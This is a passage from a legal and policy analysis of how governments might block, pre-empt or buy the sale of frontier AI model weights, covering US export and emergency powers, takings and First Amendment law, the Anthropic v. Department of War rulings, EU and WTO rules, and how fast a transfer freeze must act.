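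In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept all lawful military uses of Claude. He reportedly threatened to compel the company under the Act or label it a supply-chain risk if it refused. Anthropic replied that the threats were contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. Hegseth chose to label the company a supply-chain risk rather than invoke the Act.

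An order for weights would have been harder to justify than an order for service. Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for an item it does not supply. A laboratory that sells only hosted access can argue that it does not supply weights. The laboratory in the hypothetical sale has agreed to sell its weights for $2 billion, so it would have difficulty making that argument.

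The allocation power has worked somewhat like pre-emption before. In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to control exports of masks, respirators and gloves. Customs officers held shipments while the agency decided whether to release them, keep them in the country or buy them under a priority order. The agency could do this because protective equipment was scarce. That reasoning is hard to apply to weights, because the laboratory can make another copy for the government at almost no cost. Officials would have to argue that the country needed to deny the model to others, which is closer to the purpose of an export control.

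Another federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission. The owner can sue for compensation but cannot stop the use. The law does not mention trade secrets. Nobody can patent a file of weights as such, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects one, because American law requires a human author and a training program sets the numbers. Even if copyright applied, the law would only let the government use a copy it already had, and would not let officials force the laboratory to hand one over.

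Secrecy orders have a similar gap. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if an agency finds that publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. Around 6,000 have been in force in recent years. An order could cover a new training method described in a patent application, but not methods or weights that a laboratory keeps secret instead of applying for a patent.

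| American power | What officials can do | Main difficulty with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent domain | Take property and pay compensation | Probably needs a new statute |
| Priority orders | Make a company fill a government order first | Companies may refuse orders for items they do not supply |
| Allocation | Direct scarce supplies to national defense | A file that anyone can copy is not scarce |
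| 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | Use a patented or copyrighted work and pay later | Leaves out trade secrets and gives no right to a copy |
| Secrecy order | Forbid disclosure of an invention | Applies only to patent applications |

The last two powers fit weights badly because they come from patent and copyright law. An inventor describes an invention to the patent office in return for protection, so officials know what exists and whom to contact. The owner of a trade secret makes no such disclosure. A trade secret's value also depends on secrecy, so a government could destroy that value by handling the file carelessly.

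### An option over the invented sale

No state is known to have or to have proposed a pre-emption right over model weights, although lesser-known proposals may exist. Debate about state ownership of AI has mostly concerned whole companies. The Cairo Review describes measures ranging from mandatory reporting to nationalization, and mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. It describes a direct takeover as unlikely without a crisis, partly because questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property are unresolved. A right to buy a single model would raise some of the same questions on a smaller scale.

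Suppose a law gives the government 30 days to buy the weights in the hypothetical sale. The right should arise when the laboratory signs any agreement to give someone else title to covered weights, a copy of them, or control of a server that holds them. It would then apply to licenses as well as sales. In a bankruptcy, the administrator would have to notify the government before accepting a bid. If the laboratory copied weights to its own server abroad, there would be no price for the government to match, so the government would have to control the transfer by requiring an export license.

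| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The parties sign, and the laboratory notifies the government; the standstill begins |
| 3 | Officials confirm that the notice is complete or list what is missing |
| 4–25 | Officials test the model on the laboratory's servers and check the price |
| 30 | The government buys the weights, or its right ends |
| 40 | Latest date for payment and delivery to the government |
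| 60 | Original delivery date, which still stands if the government does not buy |

The notice would include the contract, any side agreements and a list of every existing copy. If anything was missing, the 30 days would start when the laboratory supplied it. To avoid a repeat of *Beyeler*, the law should set a final deadline, such as 60 days after officials learned the essential facts from any source. During the standstill, the laboratory could not give the buyer an evaluation copy, an adapter or a password to the server.

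The government should pay roughly what the laboratory gives up. The contract price, P, is the natural starting point, but the government may not be buying the same thing as the foreign company. The law could therefore set the price as

price = P + L − K

where L is the value of rights that the laboratory would have kept under the contract but loses to the government, and K is the value of rights that it would have given up but now keeps. Suppose the contract let the laboratory sell further copies, which it expected to bring in $500 million, and the government forbids this. The price is then $2.5 billion. If the contract had instead required the laboratory to delete its own copies, and the government lets it go on selling hosted access worth $600 million, the price is $1.4 billion.

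The parties will disagree about L and K. The British rules suggest a way to settle this. If the government's valuer and the owner's valuer cannot agree, an arbitrator decides which figure is correct. Each valuer has a reason to avoid an extreme figure, because the arbitrator would probably choose the other valuer's.

The buyer and seller might inflate the price to deter the government from buying, for example by signing at $4 billion while the seller secretly promises to return half. Arts Council England asks owners whether the price depends on any other past, present or future deal between the same parties. A law on weights could require the same disclosure under oath and let the government pay an independently assessed value if it finds a hidden agreement.

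At delivery, the government needs to confirm that it is receiving the model it tested. Before testing begins, the laboratory would compute a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any digit of the file changes. After the purchase, the laboratory would bring the encrypted weights, the model's design and the code needed to run it to a government data center with no internet connection. Officials would recompute the hash, repeat a few of the tests and then release the payment. The British system uses reports on an object's condition before the option and again before completion for the same purpose.

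The purchase also has to come with a ban on further copies, or the laboratory could sell the same file to the foreign company the next day. The ban should cover saved checkpoints and compressed or fine-tuned versions of the model, but it could still let the laboratory run the model on its own domestic servers. Because no inspector could prove that the laboratory's list of copies was complete, the law would also need penalties large enough to make hiding a copy unprofitable. The Italian rule, under which an offender owes the full value of what has disappeared, would be a reasonable minimum.

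A deadline of 30 days is realistic only if the money is already available. If the legislature had to approve $2 billion for each purchase, the right would usually expire before it did. The government would need a standing fund and officials with the authority to commit it.

### What the waiting period is worth

Even if the government never buys anything, its right has a value, which comes at the expense of the laboratory and the foreign company. For 30 days it can watch how the model performs and what competitors release, and then buy at a price fixed on the first day. Financial markets call this a call option. A common approximation for an option to buy at today's price is

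value ≈ 0.4 × price × volatility × √time

where volatility measures how much the asset's value typically varies over a year, and time is in years. Suppose the volatility for frontier weights is 80 percent, which is high but plausible for an asset that a rival's release can devalue. A 30-day option at $2 billion is then worth about 0.4 × $2 billion × 0.8 × √(30/365), or $180 million. A twelve-month option would be worth about $640 million.

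These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a continuously traded asset and weights rarely change hands. It also ignores that weights tend to lose value as they age, which makes a long option at a fixed price less valuable to the government. The comparison is still a good reason to keep the option period short. It also suggests that a government that wants a year-long option should pay for it when the laboratory grants it, as France did in a sense by lending money to Atos.

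The delay itself may cost the parties nothing. In the hypothetical sale, delivery was due on day 60, well after the government's deadline. If delivery had been due on the day of signing, and the model's commercial value halved every six months, a 30-day standstill would reduce that value by about 11 percent, or some $215 million.

### The effect on outside bidders

A right of first refusal lets its holder match another buyer's offer. It can lower the price the seller receives, because the holder does not have to compete. Suppose a foreign company and the government each value the weights at between zero and $4 billion, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own value. The laboratory accepts the highest offer.

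In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the government and the foreign company would each offer half of what the weights are worth to them. If the government instead has a right of first refusal, only the company makes an offer. It still offers half of what the weights are worth to it, but the government can match any offer below its own valuation. The table gives the average results.

| | Ordinary auction | Right of first refusal |
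|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's revenue | $1.33 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Government's gain | $0.67 billion | $1.17 billion |
| Foreign company's gain | $0.67 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $2.67 billion | $2.50 billion |
| Foreign company's chance of winning | 50% | 25% |

The total falls because the government sometimes buys weights that the foreign company values more than it does. For example, a company that values the weights at $3 billion offers $1.5 billion and loses to a government that values them at $1.6 billion.

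The laboratory and the government together gain $170 million, while the foreign company loses $330 million. Albert Choi developed this point in *A Rent Extraction Theory of Right of First Refusal* (2009), where the seller and the holder of the right benefit jointly at an outsider's expense. The government could therefore pay the laboratory $330 million in advance for the right, covering its entire loss, and still gain $170 million. If a law imposed the right without payment, the laboratory and its investors would bear that loss.

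The right may also discourage companies from bidding. Before offering $2 billion, a buyer has to test the model, examine the contracts and arrange financing. If this work costs $20 million and the buyer expects the government to match most offers, it may decide not to start. The government may also know more than the buyer, especially if it tested the model under a first-access arrangement. The buyer would then win mainly when officials had seen something that made the weights less attractive, so a careful buyer would bid less.

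Several British art dealers raised a similar concern in the consultation on binding offers, warning that overseas buyers might avoid the British market. DCMS accepted that the process should be quick and the owner's financial risk low, but thought greater certainty would benefit everyone. For weights, the government could reduce the deterrent by reimbursing a displaced buyer's reasonable costs. A $20 million reimbursement on a $2 billion sale would be 1 percent of the price. The government could also publish, after a delay, how many notices it received and how often it bought, so bidders could judge their chances.

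## Legal limits on these powers

If a government blocks the hypothetical $2 billion sale or buys the weights itself, the laboratory or the foreign company may sue. An American court would have to decide whether a statute authorized the government's action and whether the government owes compensation. The laboratory might also argue that the weights are speech, or that officials were punishing it for its opinions. European governments face similar property claims and are also subject to EU rules on investment between member states.

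### What American statutes authorize

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the safest legal basis for blocking delivery of a model's weights. It is permanent law, so the president does not have to declare an emergency to use it, and it expressly covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Lawyers dispute whether it supported the June 2026 order on hosted models, though Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein as seeing "at least a facially plausible legal framework."

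ECRA does not let officials buy or seize weights. Officials also cannot sell permission to export them, because the Act prohibits fees for license applications and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. Critics raised both objections in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. A demand for 15 percent of the hypothetical sale, or $300 million, would face the same objections.

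The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president a second source of authority. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, he can block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A foreign company that has signed a contract for weights arguably has such an interest, so the president could freeze the sale even if the file stayed on an American server, where the export rules might not apply. But IEEPA lets the government take title to foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, so it cannot replace a power to buy the weights.

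IEEPA might also cover hosted access more easily than the export rules do. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". But it describes IEEPA as a weaker basis for the June order, mainly because Congress has barred the president from using the Act to restrict exports of informational materials.

That exemption covers information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and gives publications, films, photographs and artworks as examples. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok, whose users exchange videos. Legion LegalTech cited it against the June order. A laboratory selling weights would have a weaker claim, because people can read or watch everything on the list, which they cannot do with weights. The exemption also does not cover some materials that are export-controlled for national security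 reasons. If a court applied it to weights, the government could still use ECRA, which has no such exemption.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly, holding six to three that the president's power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of vast economic or political significance. Legion also invoked this doctrine, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Rasser argues that if courts extend the doctrine to AI, only clear legislation will give the government a durable power to restrict frontier models.

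The tariff ruling would not help much in challenging an order that blocks one foreign sale, because IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports. The ruling would matter more if he used the Act to create a permanent licensing system for frontier models or to make a laboratory sell to the government.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) limits a president's power to order a laboratory to hand over its weights without authorization from Congress. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

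### Narrow review in court

Congress exempted export decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which American courts normally review agencies. A laboratory therefore cannot challenge a license refusal in court as arbitrary or badly reasoned. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. A federal appeals court upheld a similar exemption in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), partly because those claims remained available.

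A claim that officials exceeded their powers is hard to win. In a 2025 nuclear licensing case, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, required the company to show that the department had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and found that the company was unlikely to succeed.

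Congress has also barred courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign acquisition. The D.C. Circuit still allowed a procedural claim in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but it did not question the president's security judgment.

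### When the American government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this rule can protect trade secrets. A laboratory's closed weights are most likely a trade secret.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get pesticides approved. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for such data if the company marked it as a trade secret. The Court said that disclosing data submitted in that period, or using it to assess a competitor's product, could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because the law by then stated how the agency could use it, and the company had accepted those terms in return for approval. A law on first access should therefore state in advance what officials may keep, share and reuse.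 A laboratory that submits a model on those terms would have little basis for complaint if officials follow them.

Congress could not avoid paying for weights simply by making their surrender a condition of doing business. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court found a taking and rejected the argument that growers had agreed to the rule by choosing to sell raisins. Even a demand for one copy can be a taking. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not make a small publisher hand over free copies of its books for the Library of Congress. That case concerned printed books, but a laboratory could make the same argument about a digital file of model weights, which is worth far more.

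Blocking an export is different, because the laboratory keeps its weights. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let a railroad build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The railroad lost because it could still use the station as before and earn a reasonable return.

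Suppose the laboratory in the hypothetical sale also has a hosted business worth $6 billion. If the government blocks the sale, the laboratory keeps that business and loses $2 billion out of $8 billion, or 25 percent. The Supreme Court has upheld restrictions that reduced the value of land by 75 percent or more. The laboratory would also have a weak claim that it expected to sell freely, since any developer has known since January 2025 that the government might control weights. A bankrupt laboratory with no other business and no domestic bidder would lose a much larger share, but *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) would still weigh against its claim. In that case, the Court refused compensation to traders who could no longer sell artifacts containing eagle feathers, even though they had acquired the artifacts legally before the ban.

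Companies that lose permission to trade abroad have had little success seeking compensation in court. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), an importer sought compensation after the government withdrew its permits to import semiautomatic rifles. The appeals court held that the importer had no property right in the permits. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), the same court rejected claims from American engineers who lost jobs in Libya when President Reagan imposed sanctions. Anyone who does business with foreign countries takes the risk that the government will restrict that business.

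A standstill is even less likely to require payment. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It reasoned partly that land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. Frontier weights would not recover the value they lost during a delay. If their value halves every six months, weights worth $2 billion would be worth about $50 million after 32 months. A laboratory could use this difference to argue for compensation after a long delay, though probably not after a 30-day standstill. The Court also suggested that bans lasting more than a year deserve special skepticism.

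The government normally has to pay fair market value for property it acquires through a forced sale. If a statutory option let officials buy the hypothetical laboratory's weights for $800 million, based on training costs, the owner could sue for the $1.2 billion difference between that price and the foreign company's $2 billion offer. The government might reply that the offer does not show market value because the sale could not have obtained an export license. It could cite a 1950 case in which the Supreme Court set compensation for requisitioned black pepper at the legal ceiling price. However, courts generally ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own plan to acquire the property, so officials should not refuse a license in order to buy at a lower price.

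A foreign company that lost its purchase to government pre-emption would probably get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. A pre-emption law would therefore have to cover a displaced buyer's costs explicitly.

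An owner normally cannot stop the government from taking property, but can sue for compensation afterward. Once Congress has authorized a purchase of weights, the Fifth Amendment therefore mainly determines how much the government must pay.

### Property rights in Europe

In the 46 countries that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with property must have a clear basis in law, serve the public interest, and strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights. Italy lost the *Beyeler* case over its delayed purchase of a Van Gogh because of the requirements for a clear legal basis and a fair balance.

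A fair balance does not always require the state to pay the full market price. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that a statutory formula had undervalued their shares. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the formula because states have wide discretion when they nationalize whole industries. A government that bought one laboratory's weights by formula would find it harder to rely on this ruling, because its purchase would not be part of a general reform.

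Restrictions on use or sale often require no compensation. In 2024 the High Court in London upheld an order under the National Security and Investment Act that made the investment company LetterOne, which has Russian founders, sell a broadband business. LetterOne argued that the order violated its property rights, partly because ministers had offered it no compensation, but the court found the order proportionate.

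### Whether weights are speech

The closest American precedents come from the 1990s, when exporters needed a license to send strong encryption software abroad and posting it online counted as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The full court never decided the case because the government relaxed its export rules in early 2000.

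Another appeals court took a similar view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but needed a license to post the same code online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said the government may still regulate what code does, if the regulation serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A third appeals court applied this test, called intermediate scrutiny, in 2001 when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

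The First Amendment argument for protecting model weights is weaker than the one for source code because people do not write or read weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein 2024) describes them as functioning mainly as machine-readable instructions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns what the weights do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code, which is far more expressive.

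Barthold (2026) defends stronger protection in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails, and that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers. His argument concerns outputs, so it applies better to an order that cuts off hosted access than to one that stops delivery of a weights file. To defend delivery of the file itself, a laboratory could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy data as speech. Unlike a doctor's prescribing history, however, a list of weights conveys almost no information to a human buyer until a computer runs it.

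Under the First Amendment, restricting the publication of weights would need a much better justification than restricting a private sale. A researcher who posts weights so that others can test a claim about a model is taking part in a public exchange of ideas, as Bernstein and Junger were. The laboratory in the invented sale is delivering a secret file to one company under a contract that presumably forbids disclosure. Charging money does not remove First Amendment protection, since publishers sell books, but stopping this sale would not keep any idea from the public. The export rules currently do not restrict published weights, so they do not need that stronger justification.

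Even if weights were speech, the government could win a First Amendment challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because the government feared that China would obtain data on some 170 million American users.

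### Licensing with First Amendment safeguards

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Congress would then not have to rewrite the system if a court later ruled that they are.

The standard protections for speech subject to licensing come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed period. If they refuse permission, they must go to court promptly and prove that the refusal is justified. Later cases also require clear criteria. The rules are somewhat looser for licensing that does not depend on what the speaker says.

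Export licensing falls short of this standard. The regulations generally give agencies 90 days to resolve an application, but several events pause this period. Officials can refuse a license on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the applicant has little ability to challenge their reasoning in court. The *Bernstein* panel objected to similar features of the encryption rules.

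Rasser's proposal comes closer, although he does not base it on free speech. He would allow a 72-hour emergency review of an acute threat, followed by a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the government independently validated the threat and issued a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review the result. These deadlines would fit within the sixty days before delivery in the invented sale. The main difficulty would be secret evidence, which a judge might have to examine without showing it to the laboratory.

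### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

An order can have a sound legal basis and still be unlawful because officials issued it for a forbidden reason. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to two rulings on this point, both about government purchasing rather than exports.

On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

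In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which concerned the directives and one of the designations, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and a Pentagon memorandum said its risk level had risen partly because of its hostility in the press. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. The government could not show that it would have taken the same measures without the public criticism.

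Lin also found that the government violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and excluding it from federal work without notice or a chance to respond. The memorandum assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter a model already running on military systems. With notice, the company could have explained that it had no such access. Lin accepted that officials may act before giving notice in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before they can freeze it.

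Lin also held that the designation exceeded 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported in October that Lin had granted a permanent injunction.

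The government won the other case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product and does not require an adversary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

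The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that prompt notice with a chance to contest the decision was enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds restrictions into its products.

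Neither ruling prevents the government from naming a single company in an export order. A laboratory that shows only that officials left its competitors alone will probably lose, because courts require only a rational reason for the difference. Unequal treatment is more useful as evidence of retaliation, especially if officials have publicly attacked the laboratory. An order is more likely to survive a legal challenge if officials write down the technical evidence before issuing it and apply the same test to comparable models.

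Much of Lin's reasoning would not apply to an export order, because her findings on the statute and on the quality of the Pentagon's reasoning depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover ECRA decisions. Her constitutional findings would apply, but a district judge's rulings do not bind other courts. The D.C. Circuit's decision binds the court in Washington where Legion sued.

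The exception for emergencies suits weights well, since a laboratory can send a file as easily as a suspect can move money. But if the laboratory has agreed to deliver in sixty days, or a standstill bars delivery, officials have time to give notice and hear its reply. A laboratory that wins only on procedure may gain little at first. Lin noted that in several security cases the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency but left it in force.

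### Golden shares in the EU's internal market

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the main limits on golden shares in two judgments on June 4, 2002, both about energy companies.

France had kept a special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that let the government refuse to approve large shareholdings and oppose sales of certain assets. The Court accepted that protecting oil supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim, but ruled against France because investors could not tell when the government would refuse.

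Belgium won its case over golden shares in two gas companies, which let a minister oppose transfers of pipelines and other strategic assets. The minister could intervene only after a transfer and within strict time limits, and had to give reasons connected with national energy policy, which a court could review. A pre-emption right over weights could follow this model by covering only listed files, giving the state 30 days to act and requiring it to give reasons. Acting after a transfer would be of little use for weights, so the law would also need a standstill that bars the transfer during the review. The state would have to justify this stricter measure by showing that nobody can reliably retrieve a copied file.

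The Court also examines whether the security concern is serious enough. In 2023 it ruled in *Xella Magyarország* that Hungary could not block an EU company with foreign owners from buying a gravel quarry, because local gravel supply was not a fundamental interest of society. Protection against cyberattacks would be a much stronger justification. But if France pre-empted a sale to a German company, it would still have to explain why a buyer under EU jurisdiction was a threat. States have more freedom to restrict investors from outside the EU.

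### World trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to prohibit or restrict exports of goods to one another, though they may tax them. China lost a case under this rule in 2014 over its export quotas on rare earths. The rule may not apply to weights sent over the internet, because governments disagree about whether such a file is a good, a service or neither. A hard drive containing the weights is more clearly a good.

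WTO rules also have a security exception. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including when the action relates to military supplies or is taken during an emergency in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed, but left the choice of measures largely to the government. The exception might cover a control aimed at military hacking, but should not cover one meant to protect a national laboratory from competition.

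Enforcement of WTO rules is weak. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. The United States did this after it lost a case in 2022 over steel and aluminum tariffs. In December 2022, China filed a complaint about American chip controls, but no ruling is known. Even a final WTO judgment cannot cancel a domestic order, although it can allow other countries to retaliate with tariffs.

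### The legal basis of each instrument

The table concerns American law except where it names another system.

| Instrument | Strongest legal basis | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| General export license | ECRA, for delivery of a file abroad | Speech objections if it covers publication |
| Letter to one company | ECRA and the end-use rules, if evidence links the buyer to a listed risk | Signs of retaliation or a missing record |
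| Emergency order under IEEPA | Power to block dealings in property with a foreign interest | Needs a declared emergency and may not cover informational materials |
| Review of a sale | Foreign investment law for companies; the 2021 Act in Britain, which also covers assets | American law seldom covers weights sold alone |
| Standstill | *Tahoe-Sierra*, if the delay is short | Needs a new statute for most sales of weights |
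| Pre-emption right | Payment of the agreed price, in both American and European law | Needs a new statute, with precise criteria in the EU |
| Purchase option | A contract that the laboratory accepts | A formula price below market value, if the state imposes the option |
| Requisition | A new statute that provides for full compensation | No clear federal power today |
| First access | The laboratory's consent on published terms | No power to compel a laboratory that refuses |

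## How fast a control must act

Even a lawful order cannot stop a transfer if it reaches the laboratory after the weights have been sent. Copying takes minutes or hours, while officials often have weeks or months to decide. The length of a review therefore matters less than whether something stops the transfer before it begins.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second carries it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

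| File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Real transfers take somewhat longer because other traffic shares the connection. Someone with access to the servers could also copy the file to a hard drive and carry the drive out.

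In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, which it needed to switch off a running service. In that time, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send 6.75 terabytes, or six complete copies of a one-terabyte model. A laboratory that has not started sending weights needs no time to comply with an order not to send them, so a letter about weights should take effect on receipt.

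An order that arrives during a transfer can still help, because a recipient with only part of the file normally cannot run the model. At 1 gigabit per second, about two-thirds of a one-terabyte file transfers in 90 minutes.

### When each legal period starts

The periods below are in calendar days unless the table gives working days.

| Procedure | Time allowed | When it starts | Is the transfer frozen meanwhile? |
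|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | No fixed length | When the company receives it | Yes, until BIS withdraws the letter or grants a license |
| US export license | 90 days, not counting pauses | When BIS registers the application | Yes, if the transfer already needs a license |
| US investment review (CFIUS) | 45 + 45 + 15 days | The business day after staff find the notice complete | Only if CFIUS suspends the deal |
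| UK investment review | 30 + 45 working days, or longer by agreement | When ministers call in the deal | For company purchases that need approval; otherwise only under an interim order |
| EU screening under the 2019 regulation | 35 days for comments from other governments, or longer if they ask questions | When they receive complete information | Depends on national law |
| US preview of frontier models | Up to 30 days | When the developer gives access | No |
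| French pre-emption of art | 15 days | At the auction, or when the auction house reports a private sale | In practice, because the auction house still has the work |
| Italian pre-emption of art | 60 days | When the ministry receives a complete notice | Yes |
| British export deferral for art | Usually 2–4 months, then normally up to 6 more | When the minister defers the license | Export only |

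The 90 days for an American license include time for a dispute that goes to the president. BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency 9 days for initial processing, and other departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. The remaining 51 days are for appeals between departments, through two committees and a review board. An application that no department disputes could therefore get an answer in about 39 days.

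The time limit for deciding a license application is paused while the applicant answers questions, or while officials check the recipient or seek assurances from its government. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS had also put applications on hold that February and had built up a backlog. The regulation does not grant a license automatically when officials miss a deadline, so the application stays pending and the exporter must keep waiting.

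In an American investment review, a slow decision can benefit the buyer. CFIUS must decide separately to suspend a deal, and its 105 days do not begin until it has a complete notice. If the parties agree that the deal is covered, the statute, in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, gives CFIUS ten business days to comment on the notice or accept it. CFIUS can extend an investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The parties can also withdraw the notice with CFIUS's permission and file again, which starts a new review.

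The British periods total about the same. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers have 30 working days after calling in a deal and can add another 45, for a total of about 105 calendar days. If the parties notify a deal, it first goes through a separate screening of up to 30 working days. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that 95.5 percent of deals receive approval at that stage, so few parties wait the full time.

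Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners." This text resolves a conflict between press accounts of the American preview.

### Freezing the transfer first

Whether a control is fast enough depends on three times, all counted from the day the parties sign. Officials learn of the transfer after N days, they need a further F days to impose a binding freeze, and the recipient has a complete copy after C days. The freeze works only if

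N + F < C

This condition does not depend on how long the review takes. In the hypothetical $2 billion sale, delivery is due on day 60. If the laboratory must notify officials by day 3 and they take four days to issue a freeze, the transfer is blocked from day 7, and officials can complete a 105-day review. If they learn of the sale from a newspaper on day 61, after delivery, even a one-hour review would be too late.

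A freeze also has to last as long as the review. If the freeze ended on day 90 and the review on day 105, the laboratory could deliver the model weights in between.

A laboratory may upload weights to its own server abroad with no signing date or announcement to alert officials. The upload may take perhaps 13 minutes, which is too short for any agency to receive a report, consider it and send an order. The prohibition therefore has to be in force already, as it is when a general rule requires a license. A power to act within 72 hours is useful against a planned sale but not a surprise transfer.

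### Notice and control inside the laboratory

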